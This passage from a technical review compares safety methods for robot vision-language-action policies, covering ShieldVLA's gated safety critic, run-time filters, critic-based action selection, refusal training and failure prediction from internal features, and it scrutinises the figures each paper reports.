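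Zhang and colleagues found that SafeVLA completed 86.5% of attempts at the Safety-CHORES navigation task, with a safety cost of 1.85 per attempt. *ShieldVLA* reports almost the same cost for SafeVLA, 1.82, but a success rate of only 59%. Much of the gap probably arises because *ShieldVLA* counts an attempt as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without any violation.

A safety estimate can enter the system in three places. SafeVLA adds a weighted cost to the policy's objective and then runs the policy alone. A Latent Safety Filter leaves the policy unchanged and checks each action while the robot works. ShieldVLA, which Manan Tayal and Akshay Nambi published in 2026, trains a separate safety critic, uses it to decide what the policy should learn from each step, and removes it after training.

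### Switching between reward and recovery

SafeVLA's policy trains on a weighted mix of reward and cost at every step. Tayal and Nambi instead use the critic as a gate that selects one kind of training or the other. Let Q_safe(s, a) be the critic's score for the policy's average action in state *s*, and let δ be a threshold. The policy trains to minimise

L_reward, if Q_safe(s, a) > δ

−β Q_safe(s, a), otherwise

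L_reward is the ordinary PPO loss for task reward. The second line pushes the policy towards actions that the critic scores as safer, regardless of the task.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and a wheeled robot is heading for a ball behind an obstacle. Far from the obstacle, driving forward scores 0.6, so the policy learns only how to reach the ball faster. Close to the obstacle, driving forward scores −0.2 and turning left scores 0.3, so training shifts the policy's action towards the left turn, even if that takes the robot away from the ball. Once the policy's action there scores above 0.1, training for reward resumes.

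The policy learns to recover this way, so the robot needs no second policy. The method still includes a Lagrangian weight, β, but it affects only steps the gate has marked as dangerous.

The critic trains alongside the policy on stored steps, using the discounted reachability recursion. In the two Safety-CHORES tasks, its training target uses the best of the 20 possible next actions, as that recursion requires. In the other three environments, the target uses the current policy's next action, so the critic evaluates that policy and can be too pessimistic, like a risk critic. This pessimism matters less than it would in a filter, because the critic only pushes the policy towards safer actions and doesn't block any.

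### Safety scores from a vision-language model

The critic needs a safety margin for each camera image. Tayal and Nambi get it from Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that scores each image from 0 to 1 on several questions. For the wheeled robot, the questions are how close the nearest obstacle is (weight 5), whether the robot is heading for it (4), whether the two are touching (5), whether part of the obstacle is hidden (2) and how little room is left to manoeuvre (3). An image with scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0.3 has a weighted total of 7.8 out of 19.

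The margin is then

l = −(aρ + b)

where ρ is the total. A logistic regression chooses *a* and *b* so that the margin is negative for images that probably come from an unsafe episode. If *a* were 0.5 and *b* were −3, the image above would have a margin of −0.9. The method needs only one label per episode, for whether anything unsafe happened. However, every image from an unsafe episode counts as unsafe in the regression, including those from long before the trouble.

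These scores only weakly separate safe images from unsafe ones. On 160 positions of the wheeled robot, weighted towards dangerous ones, the AUROC was 0.512 with the original questions and 0.608 after a larger model suggested two more questions. On Safety-CHORES navigation it was 0.548, but the only reference there was a label for the whole episode.

A smaller scorer, which tended to give the same answer to every question, reached an accuracy of at most 0.550 on the wheeled robot's positions. In a test of 50 episodes, a policy trained with it did about as well as one trained with the larger scorer, with safe success of 56% versus 54% and a cost of 7.59 versus 6.90. Either label quality made little difference in this environment, or accuracy on the most difficult images poorly predicts what the critic can learn.

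### Results in five environments

Tayal and Nambi tested ShieldVLA only in simulation. In Dubins-VL, a small controller, not a full VLA, steers a car around circular obstacles. In TurtleBot-Nav, a wheeled robot drives to a coloured ball. The two Safety-CHORES tasks are navigation and fetching an object. In Franka-Reach, an arm must reach past an upright cylinder. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without a violation, then the cost per attempt.

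| Environment | Reward only | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 8% / 45.7 | 22% / 2.66 | 18% / 1.31 | 32% / 1.30 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 30% / 22.2 | 34% / 14.6 | 38% / 12.1 | 54% / 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 45% / 13.2 | 59% / 1.82 | 24% / 1.22 | 68% / 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 15% / 14.1 | 34% / 8.98 | 18% / 6.34 | 49% / 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 10% / 45.0 | 34% / 13.4 | 29% / 6.80 | 45% / 3.50 |

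VisionCBF is a run-time filter that applies a control barrier function to camera images, so the table covers all three designs. It had a lower cost than SafeVLA in every environment but fewer safe successes in four of the five. On Safety-CHORES navigation it even had a lower cost than ShieldVLA, but its safe success rate was only 24%, about half that of the policy trained for reward alone. The low cost may partly reflect how little progress the robot made, since a robot that moves less has fewer chances to collide. The paper describes only two of its baselines, reward-only training and SafeVLA, so it is unclear how carefully Tayal and Nambi tuned VisionCBF.

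ShieldVLA had the highest safe success rate on every benchmark. On Dubins-VL, a version of its critic that used the true distance to the obstacles did even better, with 38% safe success and a cost of 1.13. However, safe success and cost overlap, because a completed task counts as a failure if it involves any violation. The table therefore can't show whether ShieldVLA's policy completes more tasks than SafeVLA's or completes a similar number with fewer violations.

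Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its results support. The abstract gives an average cost reduction of 57% relative to SafeVLA. The five reductions in the table range from 21% to 74% and average about 47%, while calculating the reduction from the summed costs gives 55%. The text also describes the cost on Dubins-VL as zero, but the table lists it as 1.3.

ShieldVLA exceeded its cost budget in two environments, with a cost of 6.90 against a budget of 3 on TurtleBot-Nav and 3.50 against a budget of 2 on Franka-Reach. The TurtleBot's test episodes could last four times as long as its training episodes, which may explain the excess there.

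Tayal and Nambi trained ShieldVLA with three random seeds in each environment but report only a single result for SafeVLA. On Safety-CHORES navigation, ShieldVLA's cost had a standard deviation of 0.23 across seeds, so its lead of 0.38 over the single SafeVLA result could be partly due to chance. Its leads on TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach are much larger than the variation between seeds.

Fan and colleagues' preference training shows how misleading a single run can be. Averaged over three seeds, 90.8% of its rollouts were safe. The best seed reached 94.5%, so the other two averaged about 89%. With only one run, Fan and colleagues might have reported a gain of 4 points or nearly 10.

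ShieldVLA also needs a threshold, δ, even though it has no filter at run time. On Dubins-VL, raising δ from 0 to 0.05 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.82 and raised success from 42% to 46%. At 0.15, the cost was 0.08 and success was 41%. The default of 0.2 gave 37% success, so a smaller value would have been better. The main results give 32% for the same default, perhaps because the environment's description defines success simply as reaching the goal.

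### The same critic as a penalty

ShieldVLA differs from SafeVLA in its critic, labels and gate, so the main results can't show which of these helped. Tayal and Nambi therefore ran a test on TurtleBot-Nav that kept the critic and labels but replaced the gate with a Lagrangian penalty.

| Method on TurtleBot-Nav | Safe success | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 34% | 14.6 |
| ShieldVLA's critic as a penalty | 33% | 7.80 |
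| ShieldVLA's critic as a gate | 54% | 6.90 |

The new critic and labels account for most of the drop in cost, from 14.6 to 7.8. The gate lowered the cost a little further, but its main effect was to raise safe success from 33% to 54%.

The usual explanation would be that a penalty makes the policy too cautious in places where there is no danger. But the penalty in this test is

λ max(0, −Q_safe(s, a))

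which is zero whenever the score is positive. In safe states, both versions train on reward alone. They differ in dangerous states, where the penalised policy still trains partly on reward and the gated policy trains only on safety. The gate also acts slightly earlier, because δ is 0.1 on this task.

The experiment is therefore better evidence for ignoring the task in dangerous states than for removing penalties from safe ones. This is plausible because the simulator puts the obstacle on the line between the robot and the ball, and rewards the robot for progress towards the ball. Reward and safety conflict near the obstacle, so training on a mixture of the two may leave the robot poor at both reaching the ball and avoiding the obstacle.

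The comparison covers one environment, and the paper reports only one pair of numbers for the penalised version. The shared critic had also trained on the gated policy's attempts, so it may have estimated risk more accurately for that policy than for the penalised one. Still, few experiments on pretrained robot policies isolate the effect of the objective this well.

Tayal and Nambi did not run the same critic as a filter on the original policy, which would have completed the comparison of the three designs. Keeping the critic on the robot after training would also show how many of the remaining violations it could catch.

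### When a yes-or-no label is enough

Tayal and Nambi also replaced the vision-language scores with a plain collision signal, whose margin was 1 for safe states and −5 for collisions. They left the critic's architecture and the gate unchanged.

| Environment | Yes-or-no label: safe success / cost | Vision-language score: safe success / cost |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | 31% / 2.80 | 54% / 6.90 |
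| Safety-CHORES Nav | 65% / 1.60 | 68% / 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 60% / 7.14 | 49% / 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 25% / 1.20 | 45% / 3.50 |

With the yes-or-no label, task performance collapses in two of the four environments in the table, TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach, although the paper describes a collapse in three. Cost in those two was also less than half as high. The difference is small on Safety-CHORES navigation, and on the fetching task the yes-or-no label led to more safe successes.

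A yes-or-no label gives the critic no information about distance, which is also why LatentCBF uses a smoother margin. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the gate therefore activates too early and keeps the policy out of safe areas. Their explanation fits the two environments where both success and cost fell, but not the fetching task.

These results also allow a cleaner comparison with SafeVLA, because Tayal and Nambi used SafeVLA's method of updating the policy for the Safety-CHORES tasks. With yes-or-no labels, ShieldVLA had 65% safe success on navigation, compared with 59% for SafeVLA, and 60% on fetching, compared with 34%. Its safety costs were also somewhat lower on both. ShieldVLA's lead on these tasks therefore doesn't depend on the vision-language model.

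### New colours and lighting

Tayal and Nambi tested the trained policies under unfamiliar conditions by changing the colours of obstacles and scenery, then the lighting, then both. The policies received no further training. ShieldVLA had the lower cost in all nine combinations of task and change.

| Task | SafeVLA's cost: normal → new colours → both changes | ShieldVLA's cost: normal → new colours → both changes |
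|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | 14.6 → 22.6 → 22.7 | 6.9 → 7.8 → 10.7 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 1.82 → 3.42 → 3.27 | 1.44 → 1.17 → 0.77 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 8.98 → 15.1 → 12.7 | 5.50 → 6.20 → 7.18 |

SafeVLA's rise on the fetching task is close to what Zhang and colleagues measured themselves. ShieldVLA's safe success changed by no more than 5 percentage points in any condition.

Tayal and Nambi attribute the result to the critic. They argue that its scores fall when images look unfamiliar, so the gate activates earlier and steers the policy into recovery. This can't be right, because the gate operates only during training and the robot runs without it. The cause must lie in the policy itself. Recovery practice may have taught it to stay farther from obstacles, so a small error in judging their position doesn't cause a violation. The experiments don't test this or explain why the cost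 on Safety-CHORES navigation was lower under the changes than without them.

### A filter and retraining from one checkpoint

*SafeDojo* compares run-time filtering with further training of the same policy, a fine-tuned OpenVLA. The filter is AEGIS, the geometric one from *VLSA*, and the further training uses SafeVLA. The table gives results with obstacles near the target object and farther away.

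| Method | Near: task success | Near: success without a collision | Far: task success | Far: success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 52.1% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| AEGIS filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 33.1% | 30.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 49.5% |

Tasks completed with the filter were more often free of collisions. With obstacles near the target, the share was 88% with AEGIS, compared with 75% for the policy alone and 83% for SafeVLA. But the robot completed so many fewer tasks with the filter that safe success fell overall. It fell most on the long tasks, from 34% to 11%. In one of the four groups of tasks, it rose from 22.5% to 26.5%.

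These results conflict with those in *VLSA*, where AEGIS raised task success. That test used π0.5, which may be better at continuing after a filter has pushed the arm off its path. SafeVLA's policy was also trained among obstacles placed near the target, whereas AEGIS needs no such training. An engineer can't assume a filter will work equally well on every VLA. Because AEGIS relies on geometry, the test doesn't show how a learned critic would have done on the same policy.

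### Refusing dangerous instructions

A robot can also do harm without hitting anything, for example by handing a knife to a baby. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs dangerous tasks with safe ones that need the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a stovetop and putting it on a tray. After fine-tuning on safe demonstrations alone, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones in simulation, so learning the safe tasks evidently also made it able to do the dangerous ones.

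Chen and colleagues tested two remedies. One is a run-time guard, a vision-language model that uses the instruction and camera image to either allow the task or keep the robot still. Averaged over seven kinds of hazard, the guard caught 77% of dangerous tasks and wrongly stopped 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards, such as throwing away valuables. It also wrongly stopped a third of the safe fire-category tasks.

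The guard relied heavily on the wording of the instruction. With text alone, it caught 92% of dangerous tasks but stopped 25% of safe ones. With images alone, it caught only 24% of dangerous tasks. Using both reduced the false alarms to 14%, while it still caught 83%. (These rates differ slightly from the averages above, which give each kind of hazard equal weight.)

The other remedy is refusal training. Chen and colleagues generated recordings in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, moves part of the way and returns to its resting position. They mixed these with an equal number of safe demonstrations. Training on the mixture reduced π0's completion of dangerous tasks from 33% to 4% and left its success on safe tasks at 36%.

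They also counted how often the robot reached the point just before the harm, because a clumsy policy can fail at a dangerous task without refusing it. This rate fell from 61% to 6%, so the robot had mostly stopped attempting the harmful part. On a real Franka arm, with 100 trials per instruction and harmless substitutes such as a soft mannequin for the baby, dangerous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks went from 46.0% to 47.4%.

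The paper reports how accurately the guard judges hazards and how the refusal-trained policy behaves when given tasks, so the results can't be compared directly. A rough estimate is possible if the guard's mistakes are unrelated to whether π0 can do the task. The guard misses 23% of hazards, so π0 would still complete about 8% of dangerous tasks. The guard also wrongly stops 10% of safe tasks, which would reduce π0's success on safe tasks to about 32%. By this estimate, refusal training would be better on both measures.

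That advantage may not extend to new hazards, because the refusal recordings came from the same kind of paired scenes as the tests. Most of the remaining failures in simulation involved pairs that look and sound alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. The study is only indirect evidence about the choice between SafeVLA, ShieldVLA and a learned filter, because neither remedy is a learned safety critic or a cost objective. The guard doesn't predict what a particular movement will lead to, and refusal training imitates examples without using a cost.

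### Access, training, speed and new rules

Even if two methods were equally safe, an engineer might be able to use only one of them.

| | Penalty in the objective | Critic used only in training | Critic at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the policy | Must change its weights | Must change its weights | Can leave its weights alone |
| Training | Policy and cost critic | Policy, safety critic and often a scorer for images | Safety critic, usually with a recovery policy |
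| Extra work per action | None | None | One or more critic evaluations, sometimes a world model |
| A new rule | More training of the policy | New labels, then more training of critic and policy | A new image or instruction if the filter accepts one, otherwise a new critic |

Some run-time filters leave the policy's weights unchanged but need access to its internal calculations, so they don't work with a completely locked policy. The language-conditioned filter of Tabbara and colleagues takes its input from the vision-language part of π0.5, and the attention-guided filter of Park and colleagues reads one of the policy's attention heads.

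Training can still take a lot of compute even if the critic is removed afterward. On Safety-CHORES, ShieldVLA took about 400 GPU-hours to train for 15 million steps on navigation and 700 for 25 million steps on fetching, the same numbers of steps as SafeVLA. Tayal and Nambi report that the whole image-scoring process took under an hour per environment on eight GPUs. In one case, the scorer took 26 minutes to score 25,600 images. At that speed, scoring all 12 million training steps on TurtleBot-Nav would take about 200 hours, but training took only 8. The critic must therefore have learned from fresh scores for only a small part of the robot's experience, or reused earlier scores.

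Changing the weights can also take much less compute. Fan and colleagues' preference training took 53 minutes on one H100 GPU, after they had collected 1,600 rollouts. They trained only a small set of added weights and no critic. But their policy already succeeded 99.5% of the time, so pairs of safe and unsafe successes from the same starting position were easy to collect. Such pairs would be scarce for a policy that rarely completes its task safely.

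A learned filter can be fast enough to check every action. LatentCBF scored thousands of candidates in about 10 milliseconds. The guard in *HazardArena* needed about 3 seconds per decision, so Chen and colleagues consulted it only at the start of a task and about every 20 steps afterward. These checks are frequent enough to judge whether the task itself is acceptable, but not to stop a hand that is about to knock over a glass.

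A filter's advantage is clearest when the rules change after training. Adding the new rule to the VLA's instruction is simpler, but Tabbara and colleagues found that this can have little effect on the VLA's actions. Training a specialised filter for each rule requires another model whenever a rule is added. The filters of Agrawal and colleagues and of Tabbara and colleagues avoid this by accepting the rule as a picture or a sentence. However, the sentence-based filter hardly distinguished forbidden objects from permitted ones when the objects were new to it.

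## Can a critic choose among the policy's own actions?

A filter that blocks an action must replace it with another. A VLA can often supply the replacement because its output is partly random. π0.5, for example, turns random noise into an action chunk, so the same image and instruction lead to a slightly different movement each time. The robot can sample several chunks and execute the one that a critic scores best, without changing the VLA's weights. SQRL did much the same with single actions from a small policy.

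At each decision, the robot goes through three steps:

1. The policy generates K candidate chunks, a₁ to a_K, for the current state *s*.
2. The critic gives each candidate a score f(s, aᵢ).
3. The robot executes the highest-scoring chunk, or its first few actions, and then samples again.

Some methods check the first chunk alone and draw others only if it fails, which saves time.

A policy's candidate actions are often too similar for the choice to matter. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much π0's candidates differed from one another during 500 simulated attempts. They differed widely at only a few moments, such as just before a grasp. While the arm moves through free space, almost any candidate will work.

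### Spotting danger and choosing an action

The usual test of a safety critic pools scored actions from many states and calculates the AUROC. Most comparisons are then between a dangerous action in one state and a safe action in another, so a critic can do well even if it ignores the action.

The invented example below has three states, each with four candidate pulls on a milk carton. One critic receives only the state. The other also receives the action, but its scores are scaled inconsistently across states. Higher scores mean more risk.

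| State | Candidates | State-only critic | Critic that receives the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm far from the carton | 4 safe | 0.1 for all | 0.6 for all |
| Gripper holding the carton | 2 safe, 2 unsafe | 0.5 for all | 0.2 for safe, 0.4 for unsafe |
| Carton already tipping | 4 unsafe | 0.9 for all | 0.5 for all |
| **AUROC, all states pooled** | | **0.94** | **0.33** |
| **AUROC with the gripper holding the carton** | | **0.5** | **1** |

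Six unsafe and six safe candidates make 36 pairs. The state-only critic ranks 32 of them correctly and ties on four, which count half, so its pooled AUROC is 34/36, or 0.94. But the choice of action matters only when the gripper is holding the carton, and there this critic does no better than chance. The other critic scores below chance on the pooled test, but it always picks a safe pull when the gripper is holding the carton.

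The first ability is enough for an alarm, such as the failure predictor SAFE, which uses a policy's internal features. A filter that selects among candidate actions needs the second.

### Choosing with an exact simulator

The workshop paper *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured the two abilities separately in simulation. Its constraints, such as the limits on contact force and on pushing bystander objects, mostly follow those of Fan and colleagues. On LIBERO-10, a set of long tabletop tasks, π0.5 completed 88.0% of its episodes and avoided violations in 70.5%. It did both in 62.0%, so about three in ten successful episodes broke a constraint.

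Bolla first tested selection with the best possible predictor, an exact copy of the simulation. The policy proposes actions in chunks of ten, or half a second of movement, and the robot executes five before the next decision. The filter runs the first chunk in the copy, and the robot uses it if it breaks no constraint. Otherwise the filter tries 15 more chunks and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 break a constraint, the filter also tries two fallback motions: lifting the gripper straight up by about 2 centimetres, or lifting it while moving away from the nearest bystander object. The robot uses a fallback if it causes fewer violations than the best chunk.

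With π0.5 and two other VLAs, π0-FAST and SmolVLA, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, a version with altered conditions. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the share rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, though the filter replaced the first chunk at only 4.9% of decisions. Task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%, but the share of episodes both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%.

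Perfect prediction didn't make every policy safe. In one pairing of policy and benchmark, it raised the share of safe episodes only from 40.4% to 63.4%. A gain of 30.8 points on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, is harder to interpret. It covers three tasks, one of which accounts for 24 of the 33 rescued episodes, and π0.5 rarely completed two of the three.

### Learned critics in place of the simulator

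A real robot has no exact copy of its surroundings, so Bolla trained six critics to predict the simulator's results. The training labels came from simulating all 16 candidates at each of 46,202 decisions. Five critics receive the candidate chunk along with object positions, camera images or the policy's internal features, while the sixth receives only the state.

On new object layouts, the five critics had pooled AUROCs of 0.778 to 0.864. The state-only critic, which is not given the action, also reached 0.864. The pooled score therefore measured how dangerous the situation was, and including the action did not improve it.

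Bolla then compared candidates within each of 289 decisions that had both safe and unsafe candidates. The five critics' AUROCs fell to between 0.551 and 0.560, barely better than guessing. Exact object positions didn't help, and neither did training a critic specifically to rank candidates.

The critics were still slightly useful, however. At 104 of these decisions, the policy's first chunk was unsafe. The best critic picked a safe replacement 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice. The difference is larger than the statistical uncertainty, though picking the best of several critics biases the result upward. Even this critic chose wrongly in 44% of these cases, which makes it a poor substitute for the simulator.

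Models that predict the future explicitly did no better. A network that predicts object positions had an AUROC of 0.571 within decisions, and a world model that works on compressed images scored 0.46 and 0.45 on two sets of tasks. Bolla also tested Cosmos Policy, which generates video of what will happen next. Its median error in predicting where disturbed objects would end up was 6.5 millimetres, compared with 5.8 millimetres for assuming that nothing would move.

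The training data may explain part of this failure. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions, fewer than 4%, had both safe and unsafe candidates, and all of them came from one policy. A critic can learn to choose only from such decisions. When Bolla retrained critics on all of them instead of a quarter, ranking improved slightly, but the critics didn't pick safe candidates detectably more often. Giving these decisions more weight in training didn't measurably help either. Training on many more of them, from several policies, might still help.

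### Millimetres matter

Bolla also tested how accurately the filter needs to know where objects are by shifting them in the filter's copy of the simulator. On LIBERO-Spatial, a set of shorter tasks, a median error of 2.35 millimetres hardly affected the filter's ability to detect when the first chunk was unsafe (AUROC 0.95). But the share of decisions at which it picked a safe replacement fell from 100% to 61%, compared with 28% for random choice.

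This makes sense if two candidate actions would move the arm past a bowl on paths only a few millimetres apart. A rough position estimate is enough to show that the arm is about to come close to the bowl, but not which path clears it.

Those figures cover only the rule against pushing objects. With all the constraints included, a median error of 0.01 millimetres reduced correct choices from 100% to 82%. Part of the exact simulator's advantage therefore depends on precision that a robot's cameras are unlikely to provide. Some of the advantage may come from simulated contact forces, which Fan and colleagues consider partly artefacts. Errors mattered less on LIBERO-10, where 82% of choices were correct even at an error of 9.42 millimetres. The offline tests included few decisions, in some cases only 12 or 18.

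In complete episodes, a median error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. Some of this loss has little to do with choosing among actions, because if the error places an object more than 5 millimetres from its starting point, the copy counts it as already pushed and the filter ignores any further push. Without that effect, the losses were 39% on LIBERO-Spatial and 21% on LIBERO-10.

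Errors in real position estimates can reduce a filter's safety gain more than their median size suggests. Bolla trained a network to locate objects in rendered camera images. Its median error for bystander objects was 0.56 millimetres, but one estimate in ten was off by at least 3.4 millimetres. The filter's safety gain was 6.5 points smaller with this network than with artificial errors of about the same median size. The network was also less accurate for the objects the robot was handling. At a quarter of decisions, its errors made at least one constraint appear already broken.

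The simulator also has to model friction accurately. On LIBERO-10, a 10% error in friction reduced correct choices to between 64% and 69%, a larger loss than the 9.42-millimetre position error caused. The simulation is also too slow for a working robot. The robot takes 0.25 seconds to execute its five actions, but on Bolla's computer the filter took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to approve a safe chunk and usually 5 to 8 seconds to replace an unsafe one.

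### When every candidate is unsafe

Even a perfect critic can't help if none of the actions sampled from the policy are safe. When π0.5's first action chunk was unsafe, 64 samples contained no safe chunk in 43% of cases on LIBERO-Spatial and 44% on LIBERO-10. Drawing more samples rarely solves this. At 106 decisions where all 16 candidates were unsafe, new samples produced a safe option in 6% of cases, while a brief pause did so in 42%.

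The fallback motions therefore matter a great deal. Bolla also ran the filter with each part switched off, and the result was quite different from what the rescue counts suggest. Those counts make selection look essential, because the robot switched to another of the policy's candidates at some point in nearly all of the 96 rescued episodes, and fallbacks alone accounted for only 7.

| Exact filter for π0.5 | Safety gain, LIBERO-Spatial | Safety gain, LIBERO-10 |
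|---|---|---|
| Selection and fallbacks | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |
| Fallbacks only | 10.7 points | 20.0 points |
| Selection only | 5.7 points | 14.0 points |

In many of the rescued episodes, switching to another candidate was unnecessary because lifting the gripper would have worked as well. Success on LIBERO-10 fell by 5 points with the full filter and by 7 with fallbacks alone, so selection did have a small benefit for the task. Bolla ran this comparison only for π0.5.

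This weakens the case for selecting among a policy's own actions, but it also makes the critics' poor ranking less of an obstacle. With fallbacks, a filter has to recognise an unsafe chunk and compare it with one or two very different movements. That may be easier for a learned critic than telling apart 16 similar chunks, although Bolla's comparison used the exact simulator. The fallbacks resemble a recovery policy, except that an engineer wrote them by hand.

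### Methods that improve task success

Several groups report that learned selection works well, but they measured whether the robot completed its task, not whether it stayed safe.

*Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version of this approach, Value-Guided Policy Steering (V-GPS). Its critic is an ordinary Q-function trained on about 175,000 recorded demonstrations, with the last three steps of each marked as completing the task. On a real robot arm, using the critic to choose among 50 actions sampled from Octo, a small general-purpose policy, raised Octo's average success rate over six tasks from 24% to 44%.

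A control experiment shows that the critic's choices improved the success rate. In a simulated task of putting an aubergine in a basket, a version of Octo succeeded 49% of the time, both on its own and when an action was picked at random from its samples. When the critic picked the action, the rate was 84%. Adding more samples eventually lowered the rate, because a larger set is more likely to include an action that the critic overrates. With 100 samples, it fell to 63%. With a critic trained by another method, it fell to 35%, below Octo's rate alone.

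In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) trained a critic directly on comparisons between actions in the same state. They sampled actions at recorded moments and, in each pair, labelled the one closer to the human demonstrator's action as better. This gave them 20 million comparisons without human labelling. At run time, the method draws five actions from OpenVLA and generates 16 candidates around them. The critic, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, then picks one. The whole process takes about 0.65 seconds.

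On a real arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of 40 trials, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone. In simulation, it gained 9 points on one set of tasks and 6.7 on another. Kwok and colleagues say that RoboMonkey reduced collisions, but they give no collision rates. RoboMonkey's critic has no direct information about harm, so if the demonstrator handled objects roughly, the critic learns to prefer rough handling.

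They also tested V-GPS on the real arm, where it succeeded in 30% of trials, slightly less than OpenVLA alone. They sampled 10 actions and chose among them with some randomness, whereas Nakamoto and colleagues had sampled 50 on their real arm and always taken the best-scoring one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well V-GPS can perform.

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a safety filter. It labels action chunks by the advantage a PPO critic estimates for them. A collision or a dropped object lowers the advantage of the chunk that caused it and of the chunks shortly before. The critic learns to classify chunks as valid or invalid. If it rejects a chunk, the policy tries again, up to a limit of five. If the critic rejects them all, the robot executes the chunk with the highest predicted advantage.

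The average success rate over four sets of LIBERO tasks rose from 30.8% to 37.6%, with 10,000 episodes per set. On six tasks where the policy was already strong, it rose from 86.5% to 90.7%. Picking a candidate chunk at random gave no consistent improvement, so the critic must have distinguished between the candidates to some extent. A critic that recognised only the state would have accepted or rejected them all.

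Sun and colleagues describe Pre-VLA as a safety layer and report that it catches 98% of invalid chunks while wrongly rejecting 5% of valid ones. But "invalid" here means a low advantage, so a harmless movement that wastes time can count as invalid. The test also pools chunks from many states, and they don't report how often the robot violated a constraint. (Their figures imply that about 11% of the test chunks were invalid, although the paper gives a ratio that implies 20%.)

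| Method | What the score favours | What the experiments measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-GPS | Actions that lead to completing the task | Task success | 24% → 44% on a real arm |
| RoboMonkey | Actions close to a demonstrator's | Task success | 35% → 60% on a real arm |
| Pre-VLA | High advantage, with penalties for collisions and drops | Task success | 30.8% → 37.6% in simulation |
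| Bolla's exact filter | Fewest simulated violations | Constraint violations | 11.5 to 25.7 points more safe episodes on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus |

### Why safety may be harder to rank

These results don't contradict Bolla's, because a critic can learn which grasp is more likely to succeed without learning which one will nudge the neighbouring bowl. A filter can also improve safety while reducing success, as the exact filter did for π0.5 on LIBERO-10.

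One likely reason for the difference is that training comparisons are easier to collect for task success than for safety. RoboMonkey can create them from any recorded step, because one action is almost always closer to the demonstrator's than another. A safety comparison needs a state where some candidates cause a violation and others don't. Errors may also matter less for task success than for safety. A robot that picks a slightly poor approach to a cup can often correct it at the next decision, but it can't undo a spill.

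Newer methods are designed to make critics more sensitive to small differences between actions. *VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds depth measurements, because two actions that look almost the same may differ in whether the gripper clears an obstacle. The paper reports that this raised OpenVLA's success rate by 18.0 percentage points on a simulated benchmark. Better geometric information may also help with safety, but Bolla gave one critic exact object positions and it still ranked candidates poorly.

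DIVER concentrates training on the moments when candidates disagree. For each step of an attempt, it measures how widely the policy's candidates spread and calculates how many standard deviations, ũ, this is above the attempt's average. The step then gets a training weight of

w = exp(βũ)

When β is 1, a step one standard deviation above the average counts 2.7 times as much as an average step, and a step one standard deviation below counts 0.37 times as much. Park, Kim and colleagues report that task success improved by up to 13.6 points over a single sample, and by up to 3.4 points over the best rival method.

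Bolla mentions DIVER as a possible remedy but did not test it. There is some reason to doubt it would help, since giving more weight to decisions with both safe and unsafe candidates had already failed to. DIVER selects moments by how much the candidates differ, but they can differ widely without any being dangerous. For example, a robot may have ten very different ways of reaching for a cup that are all safe, yet a slight change to one of them could knock over the glass beside it.

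## Can a policy's internal features predict its failures?

An alarm only has to recognise trouble, which Bolla's critics did better than choosing safe actions. A VLA may already compute most of the information such an alarm needs. As its network turns camera images into movements, it produces long lists of numbers called internal features. OpenVLA's last layer produces 4,096 of these numbers for each token, the unit in which the network processes text, images and actions. If they change in a recognisable way when a task is going wrong, a very small extra network could raise an alarm without a simulator or any change to the policy.

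In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as a sequence of tokens. They wanted one failure predictor that also works on tasks not in its training data, because users can give a VLA any instruction and nobody can record failures for all of them in advance.

A two-dimensional plot of π0-FAST's features showed that, in failed attempts at ten simulated tasks, the features drifted into the same region whichever task the robot was doing. In one attempt, they entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. OpenVLA's failures formed small scattered clusters, often because the arm had frozen. A plot of features from a real robot did not clearly separate failures from successes.

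### One label for a whole rollout

At each step, SAFE takes the features just before the policy turns them into an action and combines them into one vector, e_t. Each training rollout is labeled 1 if the robot failed at the task and 0 if it succeeded, with no label for when the failure began.

Gu and colleagues built two versions. The simpler one, SAFE-MLP, uses a two-layer network g to give each step a score between 0 and 1, then adds up the scores:

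s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the total at step *t* towards *t* in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, and outputs one score between 0 and 1 for the rollout so far. Both versions train in under a minute and add less than a millisecond per decision.

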